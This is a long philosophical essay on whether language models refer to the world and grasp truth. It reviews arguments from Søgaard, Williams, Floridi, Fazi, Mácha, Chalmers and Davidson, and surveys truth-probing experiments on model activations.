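Søgaard thinks that causal history alone makes reference too easy. A failed model that had learned only that capital letters often follow full stops would have the same connection to the training text as a good one. He also imagines two models, trained on the same text, that complete "Benny slams the" with "door". One associates "door" with "slams" and the other with "Benny", and only the first seems to have learned anything about doors. These cases count more against the claim that a causal history is enough for understanding than against the claim that it is enough for the output to refer, since a photocopier's output can refer even though the photocopier understands nothing. The historical account makes a model's sentence about the bridge more like the painted sign, but explains little about what happens inside the model.

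### What training selects for

A frog snaps at small black things that fly past. If someone flicks a small black pellet past a frog and the frog swallows it, the frog has made a mistake, even though the pellet is the kind of thing it snaps at. Frogs have this habit because most such things have been flies, which are good to eat. The history of a habit can therefore determine what counts as success.

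Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some language models, particularly those trained with human feedback, have the kind of history that makes their internal states refer to things in the world. Williams examines what different kinds of training select for. He imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and hardly anybody notices at first. A model that hasn't been retrained still answers "Warsaw" when asked for the capital. That answer is now wrong if the model's task is to name the capital, but still right if its task is to predict what people write.

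Williams decides between these descriptions by looking at how a model was trained. Next-word prediction rewards a likely continuation whether or not it is true. Human raters who prefer honest answers reward a model partly because what it says is true. He concludes that a post-trained model can have the task of giving true answers, while a base model's task is to predict the next token. A base model could still represent the world as a step towards predicting text. For example, to imitate a person who is bad at geography, it might start from the real capitals and then change some.

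But raters can only reward answers they believe. Before the news about Kraków spread, they would also have approved of "Warsaw". Developers usually also train a second network to predict the raters' choices, and use its scores to train the model. An answer about Poland is therefore rewarded because of somebody's opinion, whereas flies fed frogs regardless of what anyone thought. Those opinions are usually right, so the facts help explain the reward. But it is less clear than in the frog's case whether the model's states have the function of tracking capitals or people's beliefs about capitals.

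Søgaard objects that a model might already be so good that feedback changes none of its weights. The versions before and after feedback would then be identical, yet on this theory only the second would refer. If people shared copies of both online, some copies would refer and others wouldn't, though nobody could tell which by examining them. He finds this absurd. But an object's history makes this kind of difference in other cases. A perfect forgery of a banknote isn't a banknote, however many of each are in circulation. Søgaard's example does show that, on this theory, reference need not affect anything a model does.

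### Matching structures

A map can represent a town because the distances on the map match the distances in the town. Williams considers whether a model's internal states could represent the world in a similar way. In rats, certain brain cells are active in particular places, and cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together. Some theories of route planning hold that rats use the connections between these cells as a map even when standing still.

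Researchers have found matching structures in language models too. Abdou and colleagues (2021) compared three text-trained models' vectors for colour words with a standard three-dimensional scheme for colours. Similar colours tended to have similar vectors, though the match was modest. Gurnee and Tegmark found directions in models' activations that corresponded to the latitude and longitude of places and to the dates of events.

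A match isn't enough, because matches are easy to find. The distances between points in the activity of a frog's brain might happen to match those between asteroids in a distant galaxy. Putnam's swap works for a similar reason, since one can always find some relation for "flows through" to stand for. Williams therefore requires a system to exploit the match. Its processing must respond to the internal relations, and its success must depend on how well they match those in the thing represented.

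Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) provide some evidence of the first. When a model answered that the capital of Poland was Warsaw, certain layers added a particular vector to its activations. When the researchers added the same vector while the model was processing other countries, it often moved "China" towards "Beijing" and "Somalia" towards "Mogadishu", though it had no effect in 37% of cases. The result suggests that some relations between vectors help determine what the model writes.

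It is harder to show that success depends on a match with the world. People write about turquoise and navy in ways that reflect how the colours look, so a model's vectors might match the colours only because they match how people use the words. Williams proposes an experiment to separate these explanations. Researchers would adjust a model's activations to match the real capitals more closely, then adjust them to match the cities that people mention most often with each country. People probably mention Sydney more often than Canberra with Australia, for example, and Lagos more often than Abuja with Nigeria. The adjustment that improved the model's performance more would indicate which match the model's success depends on.

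Chen and colleagues (2023) did part of this. They moved the activations for a city's name away from the point corresponding to its actual latitude and longitude, and the model became worse at naming the city's country. Moving them closer helped only slightly. But they didn't try the comparison with word patterns. Williams adds that they scored the answers for truth, although they tested models trained without human feedback, and he thinks the task of such models is to predict text. He concludes that a model trained only on text could represent the world in this way, but nobody has yet shown that one does.

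### Combining history and structure

Søgaard is more confident. He points out that researchers have matched the vectors of models trained on different languages well enough to extract a bilingual dictionary, without using any translated examples. They have also matched text models' vectors with those of image models. He thinks this would be impossible if the text models had learned only how words relate to one another. He argues that these matches are not trivial, because the measure of distance between vectors is fixed in advance and people can interpret the relations involved.

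This makes Putnam's swap harder to carry out. The swap required "flows through" to stand for a relation in which Paris flows through the Vistula, so it fails if only sensible relations are allowed. But something then has to determine that the model's vectors stand for sensible relations, and it can't just be that people find those relations easy to interpret. Matching one model's vectors with another's also connects two representations, as Lewis's translation into Markerese did. Søgaard partly concedes this by distinguishing "weak" reference, where a system's states match some representation of the world, from "strong" reference, where they match the world itself.

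Søgaard himself thinks reference depends on both structure and history. Structure may be enough to pick out colours, because they have a rich pattern of similarities, but names are different. Two villages might fit everything a model has read about one of them, and only the history of the name would determine which village it refers to. Conversely, structure would distinguish a model that has learned about doors from one that has learned only about full stops. Combining the two theories answers objections to each on its own, although Søgaard doesn't say exactly how much structure and how much history a word needs.

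### Whether outputs need a speaker's intention

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that all these accounts leave out the speaker. They imagine that Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and takes her to mean that. Most people would still judge that she said something false, which suggests that her intention determined what "bat" meant. They extend the point to language in general. "There is something in the boot" may be about footwear in Canadian English and about a car in British English, and the speaker's intention determines which English she is speaking.

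Hattiangadi and Schoubye think a speaker can mean the animal by "bat" without thinking about her intentions. It is enough that she has a concept of the animal, separate from her concept of the sports equipment, and that this concept explains why she says the word. They think models lack even this. Developers divide text into tokens for efficiency, so many tokens aren't meaningful units. Training rewards predicting tokens, and the system picks each token partly at random. When Sita gives someone directions from Jackson Heights to New York University, she recalls facts about the subway, but on their account a model has only information about which tokens tend to occur together.

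Their requirement is modest enough that a model might meet it. Experiments could test whether a model has separate internal states for the two kinds of bat, and whether these states explain what it writes. Hattiangadi and Schoubye write that the letters of "bat" always have the same vector, but as with "Muhammad", this is true only of the starting vector. A model can also choose between tokens at random and still have a stable state that makes some answers far more likely than others. Inferring from the training task that a model can have only information about tokens is close to what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy.

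Cases without any context are harder. If a model begins a new conversation with "A bat is stuck in the window", there may be no fact about which kind of bat it means. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that readers supply a meaning in all cases, as they might if an ant crawling over sand happened to trace the sentence. They call this supplied meaning "ersatz meaning" and accept that people can learn from it. If someone asks a model whether any mammals can fly and it answers that a bat can, the person takes "bat" to mean the animal and learns something true.

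### Borrowed grounding

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that models avoid the grounding problem by using text whose authors have already solved it. They use category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies objects and the mappings between them, to compare two routes from a question to an answer. A person consults reliable writings and interprets them. Alternatively, she prompts a model and interprets its output. In both cases she ends up with a set of propositions. For a question asked in situation h, the model's route is sound if

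P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h),

which means that every proposition from the model's output is also one that an ideally informed person could have got from the writings. Air Canada's chatbot failed this test by inventing a refund policy for bereaved passengers. A customer-service chatbot for the payments company Klarna would also fail if it gave correct advice about programming, because Klarna's documents don't cover programming. So the test measures agreement with a chosen body of writing, and a model can fail it without saying anything false.

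In Floridi and colleagues' diagram, the person's side has an extra arrow for experience of the world. The model's side has none, and a human reader interprets its output. The mathematics doesn't show that models lack reference, because these are choices that Floridi and colleagues defend with philosophical arguments. They argue that human writers have seen snow and felt the cold, and that their communities hold them accountable for what they say. When Alice says that Paris is the capital of France, she goes from a sentence to a claim about Paris, which is the step that Tarski's schema describes. They argue that a model only rearranges quoted material.

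But people also learn much of what they know from text. Floridi and colleagues list reading among the ways a person can connect the word "Paris" with the city. If reading can do this for someone who has never been to France, but not for a model, the difference must lie in her other experience. A defender of models then needs to know which kind of experience matters. Seeing other cities seems relevant to understanding the word "city", but it doesn't connect her to Paris in particular. She relies for that connection on the words of people who have been there, as a model does.

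### A world or the world

M. Beatrice Fazi thinks that models produce real language but don't refer to the external world. In her view, a model organises its representations into a structured whole and so builds a world within itself. Denson, in *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme*, doubts that there can be such a separate world. He draws on Davidson, who argued that we can recognise something as a language only if we can interpret much of it. Denson suggests that if we understand a model's sentences about Paris, they are about the same world as our own sentences, even if they refer to it imperfectly.

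Fazi, in *A Transcendental Philosophy of Large Language Models*, replies that Davidson misrepresented the philosophers he attacked. Thomas Kuhn, for example, came to think that only particular groups of terms resist translation between scientific theories, so people who hold theories that organise things differently can still communicate. Fazi also denies that her view makes reality relative to each system. She maintains that a model's representations form a world within the model, and that its outputs are real language because producing language always involves combining representations into a unified structure.

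Denson's objection is a problem for Fazi even if her reply about Kuhn is right. Suppose a model writes that a bridge is open, and a driver finds it closed. If the sentence was about a world inside the model, the closed bridge doesn't make it false, and the driver seems to have no reason to complain. But Denson's argument doesn't show that the model itself refers to the bridge. People may take the sentence to be about the bridge because they interpret it as English, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye would say that nothing else connects the sentence to the bridge.

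### Feedback, photographs and tools

Many current systems have more than text. Each addition gives a different way of finding out that a sentence was wrong.

| What the system has besides text | What could show that "The bridge is open" was wrong |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Other text that contradicts it |
| Human ratings of its answers | A rater who believes that the bridge is closed |
| Photographs | A recent photograph of a closed barrier |
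| A connection to the highway authority | The authority's record for today |
| Lorries that it sends across the bridge | A lorry that has to turn back |

A hotel owner can write that the bridge is open when it is closed, but an unaltered photograph shows the barrier whatever the photographer believes. Floridi and colleagues reply that a photograph is still a representation made by people, so a model that learns to match it with words has only connected two kinds of representation. By that standard, it is unclear how people's words refer to the world, since people learn about the bridge from light on their retinas and signals in their nerves. Floridi and colleagues answer that human experience is richer and involves acting on things. That may be true, but they would need a further argument to show that reference requires such experience.

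Coelho Mollo and Millière claim that images and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. A model trained on captioned pictures may learn only to judge whether a picture and a caption belong together. It could do this by matching patterns, without its states having the function of tracking what is in the picture. On their view, photographs provide a causal link to what they show but don't guarantee that training uses it.

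Tools can provide both a link and a use for it. A system that looks up the bridge in the authority's records has such a link, though Floridi and colleagues count the record as more human writing. A lorry's arrival is less easily described that way. If developers trained the system on whether its lorries arrived, the state of the bridge would help to determine which internal states survived training, regardless of anyone's opinion. This is close to the case of the frog and the flies. Williams mentions a robot with a language model that can respond to news of a spilled drink by finding a sponge and wiping it up, and there too the result depends on what is on the floor.

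Checkable results help only with the things they check. A model that runs its own programs and learns from the errors gets direct corrections about programs, but none about Paris or the bridge. It may still learn general habits from those corrections, such as changing an answer when a test fails.

None of this refutes the argument, but it does limit the argument to text-only models. Refuting the general form of premise 3 would require showing that a model without feedback, images or tools has internal states that refer. Williams describes an experiment that could support this, and according to Floridi and colleagues, Coelho Mollo and Millière have since suggested that training on text alone might be enough for such states in limited domains. If only the words in the output need to refer, a text-only model already meets that requirement on the historical account.

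### What reference leaves open

Even if "Paris" in a model's output refers to Paris, the model may not grasp when a sentence about Paris would be true. On Lederman and Mahowald's view, the word would also refer to Paris in the output of a program that copies single words at random from a library, and such a program has no grasp of when a sentence is true. A better system might have one internal state with the function of tracking Paris and another for Warsaw, but still be unable to work out what would make "Paris is larger than Warsaw" false. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept this kind of gap, and say explicitly that they aren't claiming that models have any conception of truth or falsity.

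Conversely, a model could grasp the pattern of a sentence's truth condition without referring to the things in it. Putnam's swap shows that a system could perfectly sort the circumstances in which whole sentences are true from those in which they are false, even if nothing settled what its words referred to.

Anyone who uses the grounding version of premise 3 must therefore also defend the grounding version of premise 1, that a notion of truth requires a connection to the things one's sentences are about. This is plausible for sentences about bridges, since a sentence can hardly be wrong about a bridge if it isn't about one. But the connection can't always be causal. The thinker who knows only arithmetic can tell that a sum is wrong, even though no number has ever caused her to believe anything.

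## Evidence of truth representations inside models

A model could have an internal state that refers to Paris without distinguishing true sentences about Paris from false ones. Since 2022, researchers have searched models' activations for a signal that separates the two. If text-only models have such a signal, they represent the difference between truth and falsity at least sometimes. But according to the argument from contingency, time and modality, a notion of truth also requires a grasp that the same sentence can be true in some circumstances and false in others. A signal that gave each sentence one fixed verdict would not show this grasp. The experiments most relevant to the argument keep the sentence the same and change the circumstances.

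### How a truth probe works

To build a truth probe, researchers start with sentences labelled true or false, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "Rome is the name of a country". They run each sentence through the model and record the activations, a long list of numbers, at one layer. They usually record them at the last word or the full stop because information in these models flows only from earlier words to later ones, so the activations at "Tripoli" can't reflect the rest of the sentence. They then train the probe on the activations and labels, without giving it the text of the sentences.

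The simplest kind of probe compares averages:

θ = (average for true sentences) − (average for false sentences).

Suppose each list of activations had only two numbers. If the true sentences average (1, 0.5) and the false ones (−1, −0.5), then θ is the difference, (2, 1). For a new sentence with activations (0.8, −0.2), the probe computes 2 × 0.8 + 1 × (−0.2) = 1.4. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), converts this to 0.80, which researchers read as an 80% probability that the sentence is true. Other probes start with arbitrary weights and adjust them until the outputs match the labels.

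A probe might score well just by learning that its training sentences about Rome tend to be false, so researchers test it on a topic left out of its training. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell did this with 6,084 sentences on six topics, including animals, companies and inventions. They trained small neural networks on activations from OPT, a 6.7-billion-parameter model, each time using five topics for training and the sixth for testing. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated the experiment on a 33-billion-parameter LLaMA model and added a seventh topic. Their best probes at the last layer were right 72% to 97% of the time, depending on the topic, where guessing would give about 50%. The highest score was for capitals, which overlapped with the training sentences about cities.

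Collin Burns and colleagues had tried in 2022 to find the signal without any labels. They took pairs such as "The earth is flat" (x⁺) and "The earth is not flat" (x⁻), and looked for a probe p with

p(x⁺) + p(x⁻) = 1,

where neither output is close to 0.5. Whatever the facts are, one sentence in each pair is true and the other false, so a probe for truth should meet both conditions. According to Levinstein and Herrmann, this method was often over 80% accurate and did slightly better than the models' own answers. But it reached only 62.1% on GPT-J, the only model in the study with the design that today's chatbots share.

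In 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark used the averaging method on sentences chosen to be simple and uncontroversial. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) reports that Marks and Tegmark's probes carried over well from one set of sentences to another. Marks and Tegmark also changed a model's activations along the direction θ, which made the model more likely to call a false sentence true.

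### Adding "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann then tested whether probes could correctly classify negated sentences, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", as true or false. The table gives the accuracy of their probes at the fourth-to-last layer.

| Sentences in the test | Science | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Without "not" | 82.1% | 76.6% |
| With "not", after training on other topics without "not" | 37.3% | 46.0% |
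| With "not", after training that included some negated sentences | 56.8% | 62.9% |

For the last row, the training sentences even included the test sentences without their "not". Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably found some other feature that correlates with truth in the training sentences. A probe that ignored "not" completely would have scored about 18% on the negated science sentences, because it would get a negated sentence wrong whenever it got the original right. The probe actually scored 37.3%, which suggests that it picked up a mixture of features.

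The method without labels also failed, with accuracy between 50% and 57%. At the last layer, the probe's output averaged 0.97 for sentences without "not" and 0.04 for sentences with it. This meets both of Burns's conditions almost perfectly, even though the probe only detects the word "not".

Later work offers an explanation for the mixture. *How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) describes a 2024 study in which Bürger and colleagues found that models represent truth in two dimensions instead of one. This could mislead a probe. For example, one number in the activations might be high for all true sentences, while another is high for true sentences without "not" and false sentences with it. The two numbers agree on every sentence without "not", so a probe trained only on those sentences could learn to use the second instead of the first. Training on sentences both with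 and without "not" would separate the two.

Newer probes are more accurate on certain kinds of sentences. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 probe that used activations from layer 12 of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and was 94% accurate on unambiguous statements. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025), by Ravfogel and colleagues, reports over 95% accuracy in all middle and late layers of a model of the same size, but only for statements about which language someone speaks.

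Ravfogel and colleagues also explain how next-word prediction could produce such a signal. True statements tend to appear together, as do false ones, so a network can predict a text better if it tracks whether the text has been accurate so far. In line with this, they found that putting false sentences before a statement affected how Llama 3 completed it. If the explanation is right, a model needs no feedback to acquire something like a truth signal, which is evidence against premise 3. But the signal might then mark what accurate texts typically contain, which isn't quite the same as what is true.

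### Truth or common opinion

Researchers can label only sentences whose truth is clear to them. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that many other properties coincide with truth on these sentences. Most people would accept a true sentence about Tripoli, a textbook might contain it, and anyone could check it online. A probe that detected any of these properties would score as well as one that detected truth.

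Doing without labels doesn't solve this problem. For any sentence x,

Pr(x is true and commonly believed) + Pr(x is false or not commonly believed) = 1,

so a probe for true and popular opinions could satisfy Burns's first condition exactly. The same holds if one replaces "commonly believed" with any other property.

A better test would use sentences that are popular but false, or true but unpopular. Mácha's *Language Without Propositions* mentions the myth that people use only 10% of their brains, which appears in print much more often than the correction. A truth signal should be low for the myth. A low value wouldn't completely settle the matter, because the signal might track what careful writers accept. But most people also rely on careful writers for their beliefs about brains, so tracking what those writers accept would not by itself show that the model lacks something people have.

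Probes that can only classify sentences as true or false have a further limitation. "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates" is about invented places, and one may hesitate to call it either true or false. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a two-way probe confidently classifies such sentences as true or false, and it recommends a separate class for sentences that are neither. Without that class, a high value for a sentence may mean only that the probe had no class that fit it.

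### Role-play and fiction

The chase scene with the line "The bridge is open" raises another question, whether a truth signal would match the novel or the actual bridge. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing this in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They gave Gemma 3, a post-trained model with 27 billion parameters, questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" followed by either "Yes" or "No", and trained a probe to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. Then they put various conversations before the questions.

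In one conversation, a user announced that it was "opposite day" and the model gave a couple of reversed answers. The probe then rated false answers as factual and true ones as non-factual. The probe had apparently learned to detect which answer the conversation called for. Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained a new probe with opposite-day examples labelled according to the facts, so that it would ignore this kind of reversal.

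The new probe's ratings still reversed in some conversations. In one script, the model's character describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually claims to be a god. After the researchers replayed this script, the probe rated false answers about chakras as factual but still rated answers about basic science correctly. The model's accuracy fell from 77.8% to 0% on the chakra questions and only from 99% to 95% on general ones. In another script, two copies of a model debated whether they were conscious, and the probe's ratings reversed when the speaker changed.

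Fiction had a much weaker effect when the conversation presented it as fiction. When a user asked for a story and the model wrote one about a civilisation inside the sun, the probe's ratings of related questions hardly changed. They changed somewhat more after a story about a conscious language model with the same name as the model in the experiment.

The signal may follow what the current speaker would give as the right answer. It doesn't follow everything in the preceding text, and it doesn't always follow the actual world. A novelist who finishes a chapter about people in the sun can go back to answering questions about astronomy, while an actor playing a guru stays in character. We would expect the actor to keep track of what is really true as well. Gemma might do this with some other part of its activations, because finding one direction in which the ratings reverse doesn't rule out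 a stable one. Lampinen and colleagues note that they tested few conversations. They also took the activations after the answer was in place, so they couldn't easily check whether the signal affects what the model writes.

To handle fiction fully, a model should also keep track of what is true in the story. Schouten and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Zhu, Zhang and Wang used short stories about characters with true or false beliefs. Probes could recover both whether a statement was true in the story and whether the main character believed it. The activations therefore carried two values for the same statement, one from the story's point of view and one from the character's.

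Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, trained probes on 21 models. They first labelled fictional statements, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", as neither true nor false. They then relabelled these statements as true and counted how many real truths each probe stopped classifying as true. This count measures how easily a probe can separate fictional statements from true ones in the activations. But the researchers changed only the labels, not the text before each statement, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a model reads a statement as part of a story.

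### Suppositions in the prompt

Schouten and colleagues tested whether a probe's output for one statement depends on other statements in the prompt. In one task, the prompt contains a description of a picture and calls it correct or incorrect. If "Four children are playing in some water" is correct, "The children are wet" should be true. The model has no access to the picture, so it can't answer from stored facts. In the other task, the statements are about school science.

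The table shows the average probability that the paper's most accurate probes for Llama 2 7B gave to conclusions that the earlier statements supported.

| Supporting statements in the prompt | Science | Pictures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 51% |
| Called correct | 92% | 90% |
| Called incorrect | 60% | 81% |

The signal responds to what the prompt says. The same sentence about wet children gets a different value once a description makes it true, as one would expect if the model evaluated the sentence in the situation described. In the picture task, however, the value stayed high even when the prompt called the description incorrect. Unrelated statements also moved the signal, on average about 58% as far as relevant ones in the science task and 72% in the picture task. Because it reacts this strongly to irrelevant text, the signal isn't yet a reliable guide to truth under a supposition,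 though these models date from 2023 and later ones may do better.

Adarsh and colleagues measured how background text changes the truth direction in four newer models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. For each statement, they computed the difference between the activations for a true answer and a false one, with and without the text. The angle between these two differences was larger when the text contradicted what the model had learned in training than when it agreed. But the angle doesn't show whether the truth signal then follows the text or what the model learned in training.

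### Changing the date

A truth signal for tensed sentences should also change with the date. The nearest evidence comes from completion prompts. In *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) tested four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", where the answer is Real Madrid, and the same prompt with 2020, where it is Juventus. They kept only cases in which the model got both years right.

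They then copied the activations at the end of the subject's name from the prompt with one year into the prompt with the other. The answer for the first year became more likely and the answer for the second less likely, while other answers from the same person's history hardly changed. A general component for the year, which they estimated from other subjects, reproduced at most about a quarter of this effect, so most of the effect was specific to the subject in that year. The effect was also present before the model had processed the words "played for". Hossain and colleagues had changed a model's answers about office holders in a similar way, but they did not separate the effect of the year from its effect on a particular subject.

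*Does Time Have Its Place?* (2025) links time-specific facts to particular attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between words. These heads respond to both "In 2004" and "In the year the Summer Olympics were held in Athens", so they don't depend on the year being written in digits.

These results are about which name a model produces, not whether it represents a complete sentence as true or false. No published experiment appears to have kept a truth probe fixed and changed only the stated date. *Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (2025) pairs facts with dates on which they held and dates on which they didn't. It uses these pairs to compare the probabilities of a model's outputs, but one could run a truth probe on the same sentences. The prompt would have to state the date, because van Adrichem and colleagues could not cleanly infer from a model's factual knowledge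 which year it treats as the present.

A test of the argument should combine dates with suppositions. Suppose researchers train a probe on ordinary sentences without either, using a base model that has read only text. They then leave the probe unchanged and apply it to "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for Juventus" after each of these openings:

| Text before the sentence | Correct value |
|---|---|
| It is 2010. | false |
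| It is 2020. | true |
| It is 2010. This shirt should last until 2020. | false |
| It is 2020. Imagine that he never left Real Madrid. In that case, | false |
| It is 2020. Imagine that he never left Real Madrid. In fact, | true |

The third row tests whether the probe reacts to any mention of 2020. The last two rows share a supposition but concern different worlds. If the probe gave the right pattern for many people and kinds of fact, the model would have learned from text to sort points of evaluation much as the bridge table requires. Failure would be less conclusive, because the probe might have found the wrong direction or a larger model might succeed.

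### Whether the model uses the signal

A probe can also extract information that the model never uses, which would not meet Millière and Buckner's criterion for a representation. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine an investor whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. The investor can make excellent forecasts by reversing the uncle's advice, but the uncle doesn't believe those forecasts or act on them. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) likewise distinguishes whether a probe can read a feature from whether the model uses it.

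Researchers test whether a model uses a truth signal by changing its activations. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) describes a typical procedure. The researchers ask a model whether statements are true, add the truth direction to its activations while it processes a false statement, and check whether its answer changes from "No" to "Yes". They also remove the direction while the model processes a true statement and check whether its answer changes from "Yes" to "No". Adarsh and colleagues report that changing activations along their truth directions reliably reversed the models' outputs.

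A direction that only made the model agree with people would also pass this test. Asking "Is it false that Tripoli is in Libya?" could rule that out, because a stronger truth signal for the statement about Tripoli should make the model answer "No".

Schouten and colleagues lowered the truth value of a premise inside a larger Llama 2 model. The probability that the probe assigned to later conclusions fell by up to about ten percentage points when the premise supported them, and rose when the premise contradicted them. A general tendency to agree or disagree would have moved both in the same direction. The effect is small, but it suggests that the signal plays some role in how the model works out what follows from a statement. This role may not be constant, because Lampinen and colleagues found that changing activations along a direction could have opposite effects at different points in a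 conversation.

### Mácha's case against propositions in models

Mácha thinks that language models lack propositions, the things that can be true or false, because they represent meaning at the level of tokens. He distinguishes this problem from that of falsehoods in the training text. Even a model trained only on true sentences could combine familiar words into a false one. It might have learned correctly what "Windhoek", "capital" and "Angola" mean and still write that Windhoek is the capital of Angola.

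He describes a proposition in a model as a separate unit that can combine with others and meets three criteria:

- It has a definite value, which may be truth, falsity or a probability of truth.
- One can find it and change it independently.
- Training, architecture or explicitly added knowledge links it to a state of affairs that someone can check, or to a reliable substitute such as a curated database.

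Mácha's main evidence against current models is that they fail the second criterion. In 2021 De Cao and colleagues corrected a model that had answered "Namibia" when asked for the capital of Namibia. Making it answer "Windhoek" also made it less likely to answer "Moscow" when asked for the capital of Russia. Mácha cites two other groups, led by Meng and Mitchell, whose corrections also distorted facts about related things. He infers that a model doesn't store each fact in a separate place, so changing one disturbs a whole region of its activations.

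A correction should sometimes affect other facts. If engineers close the bridge, "The bridge is open" and "Cars can cross the bridge" both become false. Mácha accepts this and requires independence only between propositions that are independent in reality, such as those about the capitals of Namibia and Russia. The effect on Moscow is therefore a fault, but it may show only that the editing method was crude, and the studies he cites are from 2021 and 2022. Changes made through a prompt can have less effect on unrelated answers. The chakra conversation reversed Gemma's answers about chakras but left nearly all its answers to general questions unchanged.

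Mácha also concedes that models represent simple propositions, each spread over a very large number of vectors. His objection is therefore to how models store propositions, and it is unclear why a notion of truth should require storing each one separately. Learning one friend's new phone number might make a woman less sure of another friend's, but she would still know what it means for a number to be wrong.

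Meeting the criteria would also not be enough for the argument from contingency, time and modality. Suppose the highway authority keeps a database with one entry per bridge, recording whether the bridge is open, and staff update each entry after an inspection. Each entry has a definite value, anyone with access can change it without changing the others, and the inspection links it to a bridge. But nothing in the database represents that a closed bridge could have been open.

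As a remedy, Mácha proposes giving every simple proposition its own vector in the model's basic layer. He takes the idea from Ludwig Wittgenstein's early work, in which the simplest propositions are independent of one another. Wittgenstein gave up this independence when he saw that even simple propositions can exclude each other, for example when they ascribe different degrees of one quality to the same thing. Mácha replies that engineers can treat independence as an ideal and handle the exceptions elsewhere in the system. He presents this as a research programme and doesn't claim to have shown that it would work.

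### Chalmers's alternative

David Chalmers, whose 2025 paper on propositional interpretability Mácha discusses at length, thinks researchers could find propositions in models as they are. He argues that they need to identify more than the concepts active in a model, because a probe that detects "ferry", "bridge" and "replace" doesn't show whether a ferry is replacing a bridge or a bridge a ferry. They also need to know the model's attitude to the proposition, such as whether it treats it as true, as probable or as a goal. Chalmers calls these propositional attitudes and doesn't think having them requires consciousness.

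Chalmers's method comes from Davidson's and Lewis's work on interpreting a speaker from scratch. An interpreter looks for the beliefs and meanings that make the best sense of everything the speaker says. In Lewis's version, which Chalmers prefers, the evidence can include the speaker's internal physical states. On this approach, a proposition doesn't need its own vector. Chalmers thinks a model's middle layers may contain propositions, because Meng and colleagues found signs that these layers store and compute facts.

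Mácha objects that the middle layers take shape through post-training and editing, and so suffer from the disturbances he describes. This seems mistaken, because next-word prediction already trains every layer, and Niwa and colleagues found year-specific information in the middle layers of models, including base models.

Mácha's other objection relies on Davidson's principle of charity, which says that we can interpret someone only if most of her beliefs are true and consistent by our standards. He thinks that models produce too many falsehoods to meet this condition. Chalmers replies that people make many mistakes too, and that models answer consistently and correctly on many subjects. Gemma's 99% on general questions supports Chalmers, although the questions were easy and the researchers had chosen them for their clear answers. Mácha answers that a person's mistakes occur within a system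 of beliefs that she can use to justify what she says, while a model produces true and false sentences by the same process. But that process might include internal states that respond differently to true and false sentences, and the probing experiments looked for such states.

The two philosophers would probably also disagree about a model that passed the test with Ronaldo. For Chalmers, activations that gave the right value after every opening could help to show that the model represents the proposition, even if they were widely spread. Mácha's second criterion would still require that someone could correct Ronaldo's club in the model without changing anyone else's.

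## Error, belief and the aim of speaking truly

Suppose a truth probe gave the right value after every opening in the test about Ronaldo, and the model used that signal to choose its words. The model would have an internal state that tracked truth across circumstances, but, like the fuel gauge, it might still have no notion of truth. According to Davidson, a thinker also needs the idea of a mistaken belief. The British philosopher Michael Dummett thought a thinker must also know that people who make statements aim to make true ones.

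### Davidson on mistaken beliefs

In *Externalisms*, Davidson calls beliefs objective because they are true or false and, with few exceptions, their truth depends on things independent of us. He also thought that nobody could have beliefs without some grasp of this. The website Notes from the Wired retells his example of someone who believes there is a coin in his pocket, feels for it and finds nothing. He is surprised, whereas someone with no belief about the coin would not be. Davidson thought that to be surprised in this way, the person must notice a contrast between what he believed and what he found, so he needs the concept of belief as well as a belief about the coin.

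According to Davidson, people get the idea of a mistake by communicating. Suppose a girl points at a bird on the river and says "duck", and her father says "cormorant". Each of them responds both to the bird and to what the other says, and their disagreement gives the girl a reason to think one of them is wrong. If she had always been alone, she might have reacted to cormorants as she does to ducks, but she would have had nothing to compare her reaction with. Davidson used the word "triangulation" for this interaction between two people and a thing they both respond to. He held that the concept of truth depends on "sharing, and knowing that one shares, a world" with someone else.

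Davidson concluded that creatures without language have no beliefs. The philosopher Norman Malcolm had described a dog that chases a cat towards an oak. The cat swerves up a maple, but the dog barks at the oak. Malcolm thought we would be right to say the dog thinks the cat is in the oak. Davidson asked whether the dog also thinks the cat is in the oldest tree in sight, which is the same oak. He found it hard to make sense of the question, and therefore doubted that the dog had a belief at all.

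Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers*, reconstructs his main argument for this conclusion:

1. Anything that has propositional attitudes, such as hopes and fears, has beliefs.
2. Anything that has beliefs has a concept of belief.
3. Anything that has a concept of belief has language.
4. So anything that has propositional attitudes has language.

She accepts the first premise but argues that no single meaning of "concept of belief" makes both the second and the third true.

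| What "having a concept of belief" might mean | Do beliefs require it? | Does it require language? |
|---|---|---|
| Passing the usual false-belief test, as children do at about four | No, because two-year-olds have beliefs | Perhaps |
| Passing a wordless false-belief test, as infants seem to do | Perhaps | No |
| Understanding that things may not be as one takes them to be | Plausibly | No, if infants can be surprised |
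| Understanding that truth is a property of sentences or propositions | No, because many people never think about this | Almost certainly |

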